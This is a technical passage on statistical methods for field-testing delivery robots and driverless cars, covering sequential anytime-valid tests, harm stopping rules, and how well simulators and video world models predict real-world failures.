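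The result for single-vehicle crashes is more secure than the result for turns across another vehicle's path. In a check against coded fields in the reports, the language model correctly labelled every single-vehicle crash but also put some other crashes in that category, so correcting its errors would make the difference larger. The reports have no field that identifies such turns, and a rough check using the vehicles' recorded movements did not confirm the finding under every weighting method.

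Jang also compared the number of striking and struck vehicles in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for every struck one, so the ratio is 1. For driverless cars, it was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Treating this ratio as a measure of safety assumes that being struck from behind depends only on how much a car drives. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that any type of crash can indicate how much a driverless car drives, because the software controls everything the car does. For example, a car that brakes abruptly will be hit more often, which lowers the ratio without making the car any less likely to hit others.

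The IIHS study can check this for Waymo because it includes mileage data. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes, and were hit from behind 40% less often, based on 13. So the low ratio does not seem to come from Waymo's cars being hit more often, although the interval for the 40% reduction barely includes no difference.

Jang's study also shows that company practices can easily distort crash records. Companies tow a driverless car whenever it can't continue by itself, even after light damage. When Jang counted towing as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared about ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. No reversing crashes remained in the sample once Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

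## Deciding when to stop a trial

A field trial can last for weeks, and the team usually sees the results as they arrive. Testing the difference between two versions every evening and stopping as soon as the $p$-value falls below 0.05 saves runs, but each extra test increases the probability of finding a "significant" difference by chance.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, worked out how much repeated looks matter. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the investigator tests the difference at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch of patients:

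| Looks at the data | Chance of finding a difference that isn't there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

A team testing robots that checks its results every working day for four weeks has about a one in four chance of wrongly concluding that two identical versions differ. If it keeps checking indefinitely, it is certain to make this mistake eventually.

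People who repeatedly check a trial's results to decide when to stop often don't realise that anything is wrong. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes a psychologist who checked the results of a well-known study after every few subjects: "It seemed like saving money."

Pocock uses a stricter significance level at each look, such as 1.06% for ten looks or 0.75% for twenty, to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Under this rule, a lymphoma trial with five looks would have needed a $p$-value below 0.0158 at one of them to show a significant difference. The $p$-value at the last look was between 0.0158 and 0.05, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. The investigator has to fix the number of looks in advance, which is awkward for a field team that may lose a week to storms or get an extra month of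 access to a site.

### Evidence that stays valid at any time

Anytime-valid tests remove the need to plan the looks. Suppose a team wants to know whether version A of a delivery robot succeeds more often than version B, and runs both in each block. The test has four steps:

1. Start with evidence $X=1$.
2. Before each block, choose a stake $\xi$ between 0 and 1, using only the results of earlier blocks.
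3. After the block, multiply $X$ by $1+\xi(r_A-r_B)$, where $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. If $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, stop and conclude that A is better. For an error rate $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is 20.

With a stake of 0.5, the evidence is multiplied by 1.5 when only A succeeds, by 0.5 when only B succeeds, and stays the same when the outcomes match. If only A succeeds in each of the first eight blocks with different outcomes, the evidence reaches $1.5^8=25.6$ and the team can stop.

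Ramdas and colleagues explain the method as a bet against the claim that A is no better. If the versions are equally good, the multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 are equally likely and average 1. No choice of stakes can change that average.

Suppose 1,000 teams each test two equally good versions and stop if their evidence reaches 20. Their final evidence will average no more than 1, or 1,000 in total. Since evidence is never negative, on average no more than 50 teams, or 5%, can finish with 20 or more. This limit holds however often the teams look at their evidence and whatever makes the others stop. This result is Ville's inequality.

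With this freedom, the same data may no longer be enough to reach a conclusion. In the 40-block example from the section on comparing systems, A alone succeeded in 10 blocks and B alone in 2, which gave a $p$-value of 0.039. With a stake of 0.5, the evidence would finish at $1.5^{10}\times0.5^2=14.4$, below the threshold of 20, although it could have passed 20 earlier if B's two wins came late. A team that also wants to be able to conclude that B is better needs a second test in the other direction, and should raise both thresholds to 40.

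A team that commits to a maximum number of blocks can use a somewhat lower threshold, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026). The team can still stop early, but it may lose the guarantee if it continues past the maximum.

### N-SCORE and partial progress

*Beyond Binary Success*, which appeared at the robotics conference RSS in July 2026, turns these steps into N-SCORE, a method for robots. The tester supplies an error limit, a maximum number of rounds, and a score between 0 and 1 for each policy in each round.

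N-SCORE calculates its own stakes from earlier scores. It sorts those scores into bins, estimates how likely each pair of scores is, and sets the stake that should make the evidence grow fastest. High stakes lose evidence when wins and losses alternate, since one win and one loss at a stake of 0.5 leave only 75% of it. A poor estimate slows the test but doesn't raise the error rate, because N-SCORE sets the stake before it has the new scores.

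The scores can record partial progress. If one robot completes 90% of a task and another never moves, a success rate treats them as equal, but a progress score separates them after one round. The researchers applied N-SCORE to existing results from RoboArena and the Toyota study of large behavior models, including more than 4,500 hardware runs and 2,000 simulated ones. The table shows the total runs needed to repeat the Toyota study's comparison of many-task and single-task training, on five tasks in simulation and five on hardware. STEP is an earlier sequential method that accepts only success or failure:

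| | Fixed number of runs | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Hardware | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 |

The paper's headline savings, up to 70% against fixed-size testing and up to 50% against earlier sequential methods, come from the simulated tasks. On hardware, N-SCORE saved 43% and 24%. Most of the saving in simulation came from the finer scores, since N-SCORE needed more runs than STEP when both scored runs only as success or failure. WSR, an older general method, did slightly better than N-SCORE on the hardware tasks, with 260 runs.

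The savings also depend on the size of the fixed test, and a smaller one would have left fewer runs to save. The paper describes its 50 hardware runs per policy and task as an arbitrary choice. One task in each set was still undecided after all the planned runs.

N-SCORE would work as well with a safety score as with a progress score. The safety score could be the robot's closest distance to a person, capped at one metre and divided by one metre. But N-SCORE compares averages, and a version that stays farther from people on average could still make more of the very close passes that matter most.

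Comparing many policies is harder because the pairs must share one error allowance. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so dividing a 10% allowance equally leaves less than 0.5% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE by passing the allowance from each settled comparison to those still open, and by using the results so far to choose which policy to run next. This method needed up to 50% fewer hardware runs than equal division, but 5,106 runs of seven RoboArena policies still left the top five tied. Outdoors, choosing policies this way could also mean that two policies being compared run in different weather, which would lose the benefit of blocks.

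### How a trial samples its conditions

The guarantee also depends on how the team chooses the conditions for each round. *Beyond Binary Success* describes three main ways:

- **One fixed condition.** Both policies always start from the same setup. The test is valid, but the conclusion covers only that setup. A laboratory can come close to this, and a street can't.
- **A new condition each round, shared by all policies.** RoboArena works this way. The conclusion covers the whole range of conditions from which the team draws, and the policies face the same difficulties.
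- **A separate draw for every run of every policy.** The policies' results are then independent of each other, as many standard tests require, but one policy may get more of the hard conditions by chance.

The paper warns that sharing conditions can make a test overconfident if the policies' results are correlated. This seems too cautious for N-SCORE itself. Whether or not the two scores are correlated, the average multiplier is $1+\xi(\mu_A-\mu_B)$, where $\mu$ is a policy's average score. Correlation within a round affects how quickly the test finishes, but not its error rate.

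The Toyota study instead gave each policy a fixed number of runs in each type of condition. According to the paper, this has a negligible effect on the error rate if there are few types and many runs. A team that may stop early should also mix the types in random order, or it may stop before reaching some of them.

All of these schemes require each round to be an independent draw from the target population. Field trials usually break this rule, because the 10 a.m. block has much the same weather as the 9 a.m. block.

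### One dry week

Suppose A uses cameras and B uses lidar. In dry weather, only A succeeds in 25% of blocks and only B succeeds in 5%. In rain these figures are reversed, and half of the robot's working days are wet, so the two versions are equally good over a year. With a stake of 0.5, the evidence for A typically reaches 20 after about 45 dry blocks, or six days at eight blocks a day. A trial that starts in a dry fortnight will therefore probably conclude that A is better. The 5% limit doesn't prevent this error because the blocks were not drawn independently from the whole year.

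The team can still draw a conclusion, though a narrower one than it wanted. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) develops anytime-valid intervals that don't assume stable conditions and that estimate the average difference over the rounds that took place. For the robots, such an interval would support the true claim that A was better on average during those six days.

When conditions change, N-SCORE supports only the even weaker conclusion that A was better in at least one block. This is because it then tests the hypothesis that A was not better in any block, which Choe and Ramdas call a "strong" null hypothesis.

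One improvement is to treat the whole day as a single round, because runs from the same day can be correlated and so provide less information than the same number of independent runs (the design effect). The tests in Lindon (2026), *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, update the evidence only after a complete cluster of related results, and allow any pattern of correlation within it. A team using N-SCORE could enter each version's average score for the day.

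This takes longer. If A leads by exactly 20 percentage points every day, N-SCORE's evidence can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 a day, so the evidence needs at least 17 days to reach 20. Lindon's tests account for how much results vary between clusters, so they may finish sooner if results are similar from day to day. But they require either normally distributed errors or many clusters.

Seventeen days can also fall within one dry spell. To guard against this, the team can require, for example, ten wet days and ten dark evenings before it declares a winner. Waiting doesn't weaken the anytime guarantee, which holds whenever the team stops. It would be better to draw the test days at random from the whole year, so that the first 20 days are a fair sample of that year's weather, but the team would then have to keep the robot and staff available for months.

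Another approach relies on random assignment. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) describes a test in which the analyst sees each result and bets on which treatment produced it. If a coin toss decides which version runs, and the versions behave identically, the odds are 50:50 in any weather, so a dry spell can't create a false difference between them. But the test can find a real difference that exists only in dry weather, so the team still needs to test in varied weather.

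### A separate rule for harm

A team may need hundreds of runs to show that A is better than B, but it shouldn't wait that long to respond if B starts hitting people. It needs a separate stopping rule for harm that can end the trial before the comparison is settled.

Medical trials have used stopping rules for decades. In draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration says the threshold for stopping a trial because of harm is usually lower than the threshold for stopping because of benefit, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*. The protocol for a kidney-disease trial, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, gives patient safety as the reason. It also warns that repeatedly checking the data can produce a temporary signal of harm.

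Some medical stopping rules would be unsuitable for robots. The *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way*, for a study of care after brain injury, had no formal stopping rule for effectiveness. The safety committee could recommend stopping if serious adverse events exceeded those in the control condition by three standard errors. If the control group had no events, about nine events in the other group would meet this threshold. That is too high for a delivery robot, because it could injure about nine people before the trial was stopped.

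A robot team can instead test each version against an absolute limit. Suppose the limit is one harmful event in 1,000 runs, and the team wants to detect a rate of one in 100. Evidence of excess harm again starts at 1. Each harmful event multiplies it by $0.01/0.001=10$, and each clean run by $0.99/0.999\approx0.991$. The choice of threshold makes a large difference:

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm if the robot is exactly at the limit | Earliest events that stop the trial |
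|---|---|---|
| 20 | At most 5% | Two harmful events in the first 179 runs |
| 5 | At most 20% | One harmful event in the first 77 runs |

The lower threshold is usually better, because investigating a false alarm takes only a few days, whereas someone may be injured if a danger is missed. The trial should stop after any serious injury, whatever the evidence, at least until someone has found the cause.

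This rule is slow to trigger if a robot becomes dangerous late in the trial, as could happen with worn brakes or the first ice of winter. After 500 clean runs, the evidence has fallen to about 0.01, and it would take three harmful events close together to raise it to 5. The team can restart the count every 100 runs, but this causes more false alarms.

If the harm rule ends the trial, the evidence for A over B is still valid, because an anytime-valid test allows stopping for any reason. The team should report that evidence even if its value is only 3 or 4, and should not describe the comparison as settled. Operators shouldn't see interim results until the trial ends. Pocock recommended some secrecy in medical trials because interim results can change how investigators behave, and an operator who believes B is doing worse may intervene sooner during its runs.

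### Software updates during a trial

Runs made before an update count for the new version only if the update would not have changed the robot's behavior in them. A team can partly check this by feeding the recorded observations to both versions. If every action matches, as it should after a change to the logging software, the old runs can reasonably count. If the actions differ in some runs, dropping those runs and keeping the rest can badly distort the failure rate. Suppose the old version failed on 20 of 300 runs (6.7%), and the update changes the actions in 40 runs, including 15 of the failures. The remaining 260 runs have a failure rate of only 1.9%, because the team has dropped most of the hard cases without knowing how the new version would have handled them.

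After an update that changes behaviour, the safest course is to reset the evidence to 1. Evidence can also be carried forward, but the combined result may not show that the current release is better. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) explains that a researcher can multiply the evidence from successive experiments if the second result would still average no more than 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the first result was. If the evidence against an older reference version is 6 before the update and 4 after it, the product is 24. This passes the threshold of 20 and shows that at least one of the two releases is better than the reference, although the evidence for the current release is still only 4.

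Resetting creates a problem similar to that of repeated looks. If a team tests ten releases in turn, each at the 5% level, and none is better than the reference, the chance that at least one appears better can reach 40%. The team should divide its error allowance among the releases it expects to test, and decide before the trial which updates will cause a reset.

Running an unchanged reference version alongside the candidate helps to separate the effect of an update from a change in conditions, much as a check does between blocks. Suppose the candidate's failure rate rises after an update in late October:

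| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| Reference | 10% | 17% | +7 points |

The updated robot got worse by 6 points, but the reference got worse by 7, so darker evenings or wet leaves are a better explanation than the update. Without the reference, the update would have looked harmful. Its estimated effect is $6-7=-1$ point. With 200 independent runs behind each of the four rates, the 95% interval is about −11 to +9 points, so the update could still have made the robot considerably better or worse.

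The team can get a more precise answer by keeping the candidate's old version in the trial for a week or two after the update and running it in the same blocks as the new one. This compares the two versions directly, using two failure rates instead of four. The reference also has to stay unchanged, including its maps, settings and any remote service it uses. If the reference runs on its own robot, wear on that robot can be mistaken for a change in the weather, so it is better for all versions to take turns on the same robot.

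## Replaying runs in simulation and checking the result against reality

A team that updates its robot every few weeks cannot repeat a season of field trials after each update, but it can rerun its old trials in simulation overnight. Simulated runs can start from the same state repeatedly, and simulated collisions injure no one. Their weakness is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. The team has to measure that gap before it can treat simulated runs as evidence about the real robot.

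"Replay" covers four methods, which keep different amounts of the original run:

| Method | What stays as recorded | What the computer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on recorded inputs | All the sensor data | Nothing |
| Log replay with new sensor data | The street, the starting positions and often other people's movements | Sensor data from the robot's new position, and sometimes people's reactions |
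| Physics simulator | Whatever someone copies into the model, such as the layout | Motion, contact and images, calculated from equations |
| Video world model | The first image or first few images | Every later image |

### A recorded near miss

Suppose a delivery robot is driving at 2 m/s past a parked van when a cyclist comes out from behind it. Under the old policy, the robot starts to brake 3 seconds into the recording, slows at 2 m/s² and stops 7 m from its starting point. The cyclist passes 30 cm in front of the robot, and a jogger running behind it stops half a metre short of it. The team wants to know how the encounter would have ended under the new policy, which recognises the cyclist's front wheel sooner and brakes at 2.5 seconds.

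The quickest method is to feed the recorded images to the new policy and look at its outputs. This is exact for software that does not steer, such as the localization programs in the forest study, but not for the new policy, because steering changes what the robot would see next. Until 2.5 seconds, though, the new policy's robot would have been exactly where the recorded one was, so the team can trust the finding that it brakes half a second earlier.

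After that, the recording no longer shows what the new policy's robot would see. At 3 seconds, the recorded camera is 6 m from the start and still moving at 2 m/s. The new policy's robot would be 25 cm further back and moving at 1 m/s, and the two robots would be 1 m apart once both had stopped. The new policy keeps receiving images from a robot approaching the cyclist at the higher speed, so the policy's later outputs don't show what it would do from the position its own robot would have reached. *DriveE2E* (2025), which describes a driving benchmark, calls this kind of scoring efficient and simple but limited for planning over longer periods, because it involves no interaction.

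### Log replay and the people in it

Log replay starts a simulation from the recording of a real run. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly, for anything from scoring on recorded inputs to simulations with reactive road users and regenerated sensor data. The fuller version rebuilds the street in three dimensions, lets the new policy steer, and generates camera and lidar data from the robot's new position.

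In this version the robot stops 6 m from the start, and the cyclist passes 1.3 m in front of it. The images are probably good, because the robot stayed on a path that the camera had travelled. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that reconstructed scenes are most reliable near the recorded path, and that areas the camera never saw become hard to render once the vehicle leaves it. If the new policy had steered around the van instead of braking, the simulator would have had to generate much of the far side without footage. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a world model for driving, therefore measures the realism of its video separately at different distances from the recorded path. This is good practice, because an average over all distances could hide poor images far from the path.

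Poor simulator images can change the result of a safety test. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same driving software through the same scenes several times, varying only how the simulator drew other vehicles, and the safety results differed.

The jogger causes a different problem, because in many log replays other people repeat their recorded movements. The jogger originally stopped half a metre behind the old robot. The new robot stops a metre earlier, so the replayed jogger ends up half a metre inside it and the simulator registers a collision. A real jogger would almost certainly have stopped sooner. According to *AETHER* (2026), log replay systematically attributes collisions to the policy when the simulation itself produced them.

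The simulator can instead move the jogger with a model of human behaviour, but then the outcome depends on the reaction time someone chose for the jogger. *DriveE2E* warns that such reactive models can be unstable or unrealistic. They may also fail to react. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) gave each simulated vehicle its final recorded position as a goal, to stop it wandering off. The vehicles then closely copied their recorded paths and largely ignored the car under test.

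Scoring rules can also introduce errors. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds scenes from dashcam videos of roadworks, points out that a simulator can penalise an accurately reconstructed real drive if the driver did not drive the way its scoring rules reward. On a hard set of scenes from the nuPlan driving benchmark, the recorded human drives score 85 out of 100, so a policy that scores 85 there may be driving as well as the people did.

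### Physics simulators and video world models

A physics simulator calculates motion and contact from equations. The team builds a model of the street, the van, the cyclist and the jogger, and can vary any of them, for example by making the cyclist appear at ten different speeds. Only the layout and starting positions come from the recording, so the accuracy of everything else depends on the model.

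Small errors matter when the margin is 30 cm. If the simulated wheels have too little grip and the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, its stopping distance grows from 1 m to 1.33 m. The old policy then hits the cyclist in simulation, although it missed in reality. The team can catch this error by replaying the old policy before testing the new one. *Cam2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds recorded drives in the driving simulator CARLA, supports a similar check. The simulated car follows its recorded path frame by frame, so the team can compare the simulated images with the originals before letting the driving software take control.

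Some simulation errors are harder to remove. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that physics simulators approximate physical laws to keep the calculation manageable, which contributes to the sim-to-real gap. Soft objects such as cloth are especially hard to simulate, and preparing realistic objects for the simulator is expensive.

Video world models avoid most of that preparation. They are learned models that predict, as images, what the agent will observe after each action. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image.

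The near miss may disappear from the replay because only the opening images come from the recording. In the first frame the cyclist is still hidden behind the van, and the image gives no sign of anyone there, so the model may generate an empty street or a cyclist who appears two seconds later. If the team starts from the frame at 2.5 seconds instead, the front wheel is visible, but the replay covers only the braking, not the approach.

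Video world models can also break the laws of physics. Mei and colleagues describe generated objects that appear, vanish or change shape. In a safety test, a failure that the model leaves out is worse than a visible mistake, because nobody has a reason to check the run again. In *STRESSDREAM*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models would show failures that could follow from a robot's actions. Ordinary generated runs revealed 54% of task failures. The figure rose to 94% when the researchers steered the generation towards failure by adjusting the random noise from which each video starts.

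Steering works only if the model has learned what the failure looks like. Seo and colleagues also tried to steer a driving model trained without collisions, and it could not generate any. Such a model would simulate the near miss ending safely however the robot drove.

### Three measures of agreement

To find out whether a simulator is any good, researchers usually run several policies both in simulation and in reality and compare the results. Let $R_i$ be the real failure rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated failure rate, and $n$ the number of policies. (Success rates work equally well.)

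The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. The rank correlation, usually Spearman's, is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks, so it measures only how well the simulator puts the policies in the right order.

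Neither measure takes account of how costly a wrong order is. Swapping two policies with nearly equal failure rates does little harm, while swapping the best and the worst could lead a team to release the most dangerous one. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weights each mistake by the real difference between the two policies:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

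The bracket $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst such mistake for each policy, then averages over the policies. An MMRV of zero means the simulator made no ranking mistakes.

Suppose four policies have real failure rates of 5, 10, 15 and 20%, and a team tries three simulators:

| | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
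|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Policy B | 10% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Policy C | 15% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Policy D | 20% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |

Simulator 2 swaps the ranks of A and B, which differ by 5 points. Each contributes 5, so its MMRV, the average over the four policies, is 2.5. Simulator 3 swaps the best and worst policies, and its MMRV is five times as large.

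Simulator 1 has a perfect score on all three measures, yet it understates every failure rate fivefold. If the team's limit were 4%, all four policies would pass in simulation and fail in reality. A team that makes an absolute claim also needs to compare the simulated and real rates directly. For simulator 1, they differ by 10 percentage points on average. Multiplying its results by five would correct them for these policies, but the same factor might not apply to the next policy or in rain.

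A high correlation can also come from testing policies that differ widely in quality. Suppose simulated rates scatter around the real ones with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the policies' real rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation is about 0.98. If the policies are all similar, and their real rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same simulator has a correlation of only 0.37. A team choosing between two successive releases is usually comparing similar policies.

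### How well simulated rankings match real ones

In an early test, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared how well policies drove to a given point in a real space and in a virtual copy of it. With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation challenge, simulated and real success correlated at only 0.18, mainly because policies had learned to slide along walls after touching them, which was possible only in the simulator. The researchers raised the correlation to 0.844 by tuning the settings for that purpose, so it might be lower for a new set of policies.

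Recent figures are much higher. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between results from a physics simulator and real results from 752 RoboArena attempts to pick up an object. The correlation for opening and closing things was also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real runs. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) also reports a strong correlation for a video world model that can generate stable video for more than ten minutes.

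*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. Eight policies started from the opening images of RoboArena runs and acted inside a video world model for 30 seconds at a time. A language model then scored the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5. The average scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard. If the eight policies were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 0.94 to 1.00. This took 100 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, far less effort than thousands of runs on real robots.

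The result depends partly on how Jeon and colleagues scored the videos. With a plain success rate, the correlation was 0.901. The finer score gives partial credit for progress, even if the video then goes wrong. In some videos, the object falls apart or changes shape as soon as the robot touches it, but the run still gets 3 points because the robot reached the object. This scoring is reasonable for ranking policies, but it leaves out what matters most in a safety test, which is what happens after contact, when a robot could crush a cup or a finger.

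The language model also scored videos higher than people did, by about one point on average across the roughly 100 videos that both scored. It sometimes recorded a success when nothing in the scene had moved. If it overscores every policy by the same amount, the correlation does not change, but the scores cannot be read as real success rates.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to show places such as an operating room, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the leaderboard. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and no robot ran in a mine. Changing the background therefore had little effect on the ranking inside the world model, but the same result would occur if the model did not simulate whatever makes a mine difficult.

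### Matching scores with different failures

Two policies can fail equally often for different reasons, and a developer needs to know those reasons to fix the policies. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether video world models reproduce the way a policy fails. It divides failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one, and compares how often each kind occurs in the world model and in a reference environment.

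For most of the work the reference was RoboTwin, which is itself a simulator, of a two-armed robot. The errors below therefore measure how far the world models depart from another simulation and not from reality. The advantage of this choice is that Zhang and colleagues could run RoboTwin again from the same scenes, which shows how much of the disagreement is chance:

| Comparison with the first RoboTwin runs | Seven world models | RoboTwin again |
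|---|---|---|
| Average error in the frequency of each kind of failure | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation of success rates across five policies | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of where in the task policies fail | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |

The model with the highest correlation for success, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for where the failures happened. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of RoboTwin runs and while putting a block down in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so a developer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong part of the task.

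Zhang and colleagues also looked for places where a small change in the scene causes a policy to fail. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps, and kept 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes whose success rates in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 points. They then measured success again with fresh runs, so that chance results in the search would not inflate the difference. They tested seven world models on each pair, and the models underestimated the difference in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%).

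In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Of seven world models, four predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

The 95.2% figure is a serious warning, but it applies to scenes chosen because the change there was large. A world model might have an equally sudden drop a few centimetres further on and still look flat between the two tested scenes. The models therefore failed to locate the danger, but the figure may overstate how insensitive they are to changes in general. The 420 comparisons also share scenes, so they are not independent.

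The study reports separate results from a real robot, the G1 humanoid, which swept up rubbish and collected clothes. Four versions of a policy made 50 runs at each task. Six world models estimated how often each kind of failure occurred, with average errors between 9 and 24 percentage points. With so few runs, chance alone would produce an error of roughly 7 points if each kind of failure occurs on about a quarter of runs, so the best models did fairly well on this measure. They did worse at showing which versions fail at which stage. One model, A2World, had a correlation of 0.47 for sweeping, the highest of the six, but only 0.05 for clothes.

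The G1 tests used different tasks and policies from the RoboTwin tests, so the smaller errors on the G1 don't show that world models match reality better than they match RoboTwin. Nobody reran the G1 to measure how much its results vary, and the study didn't test scene changes on the real robot.

### Altered scenes and safety scenarios

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) changed scenes on a real robot. The Google DeepMind team adapted the company's Veo video model to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real runs, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

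In ordinary scenes, Veo ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Seo and colleagues found the opposite, overly optimistic predictions, so a tester cannot assume that world models err in one direction and apply a standard correction.

The researchers then used an image editor to add one of four things to the opening scene: a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They also set up matching real scenes. For the best version of the policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. Across the four changes, predicted and real success correlated at 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. Predictions were less useful for comparing versions on unfamiliar objects, because every version did badly.

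This is better evidence about new conditions than the edited mine tunnel provides, because real robots faced the same changes. However, the changes were mild, and the tests used the same robot on a familiar table.

The safety scenarios required the policy to notice a hazard in the image that the instruction did not mention. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers re-enacted both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

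This is a good use of a world model, because the team found two dangerous behaviours without putting anyone's hand near a moving gripper, then confirmed them physically. But the team checked only scenarios in which Veo had predicted danger. To find out how many dangers Veo misses, they would also have to re-enact scenarios that looked safe. The paper doesn't give a rate for missed dangers or false alarms, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the robot would hurt someone.

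The runs simulated in Veo lasted 8 seconds, so the test could not reveal a hazard that takes a minute to develop. Veo was also unreliable at simulating contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

### Adapting the policy to the simulator

Physics simulators also differ in how well they predict the effects of a change. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three of them, using five policies, nine table-top tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers varied the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object to be handled. The table gives averages over these changes (SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects):

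| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects lowered performance the most, followed by a new layout, then new wording, then a new appearance. REALM was the only simulator that reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, a new layout lowered performance far more than an unfamiliar object did, so a team that used it to set priorities would have worked on the wrong problem first.

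The comparison between simulators is less certain than its decimal places would imply. A random ordering of five policies would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the true order about 12% of the time. The real ranking was also uncertain, because each policy had only about 45 real runs for each kind of change, giving a standard error of up to 7.5 percentage points. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from chance in the real runs rather than the simulators.

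The researchers then trained the policies briefly on demonstrations from REALM before testing them there, since a policy trained on real images may fail in a simulator only because the images look different. After this training, the average rank correlation with reality rose from 0.700 to 0.875 and the MMRV halved. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated results matched the real pattern of weaknesses less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

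This method has a serious drawback for safety work, because the extra training makes the policy in the simulator different from the one on the robot. That training can remove a dangerous behavior or add one, and on some tasks, such as stacking a cube, it made some policies less successful. A team can use adapted policies to choose candidates for real trials, but it should not count their simulated runs as tests of the software it intends to release.

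### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The strongest reason to use replay is that the team can change one thing and keep everything else the same, which no outdoor trial allows. In the near miss, the team could delay the braking in small steps, which nobody would try with a real cyclist, and find the delay at which the robot no longer stops in time. At 2 m/s, a delay of 0.15 seconds uses up the whole 30 cm. To repeat a run exactly, the team also has to fix the random numbers that the policy and the simulator use. Otherwise results can differ between runs from the same starting scene, as they did when Zhang and colleagues reran RoboTwin.

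Wang and colleagues add that simulated trials reset faster and let the tester control starting positions. A team could save every near miss from its field trials and replay them all after each update. If a replay produced a new collision, the team would check the video to decide whether the policy or the simulation was at fault, as with the jogger. If the policy seems to be at fault, the team can stage the encounter with a dummy.

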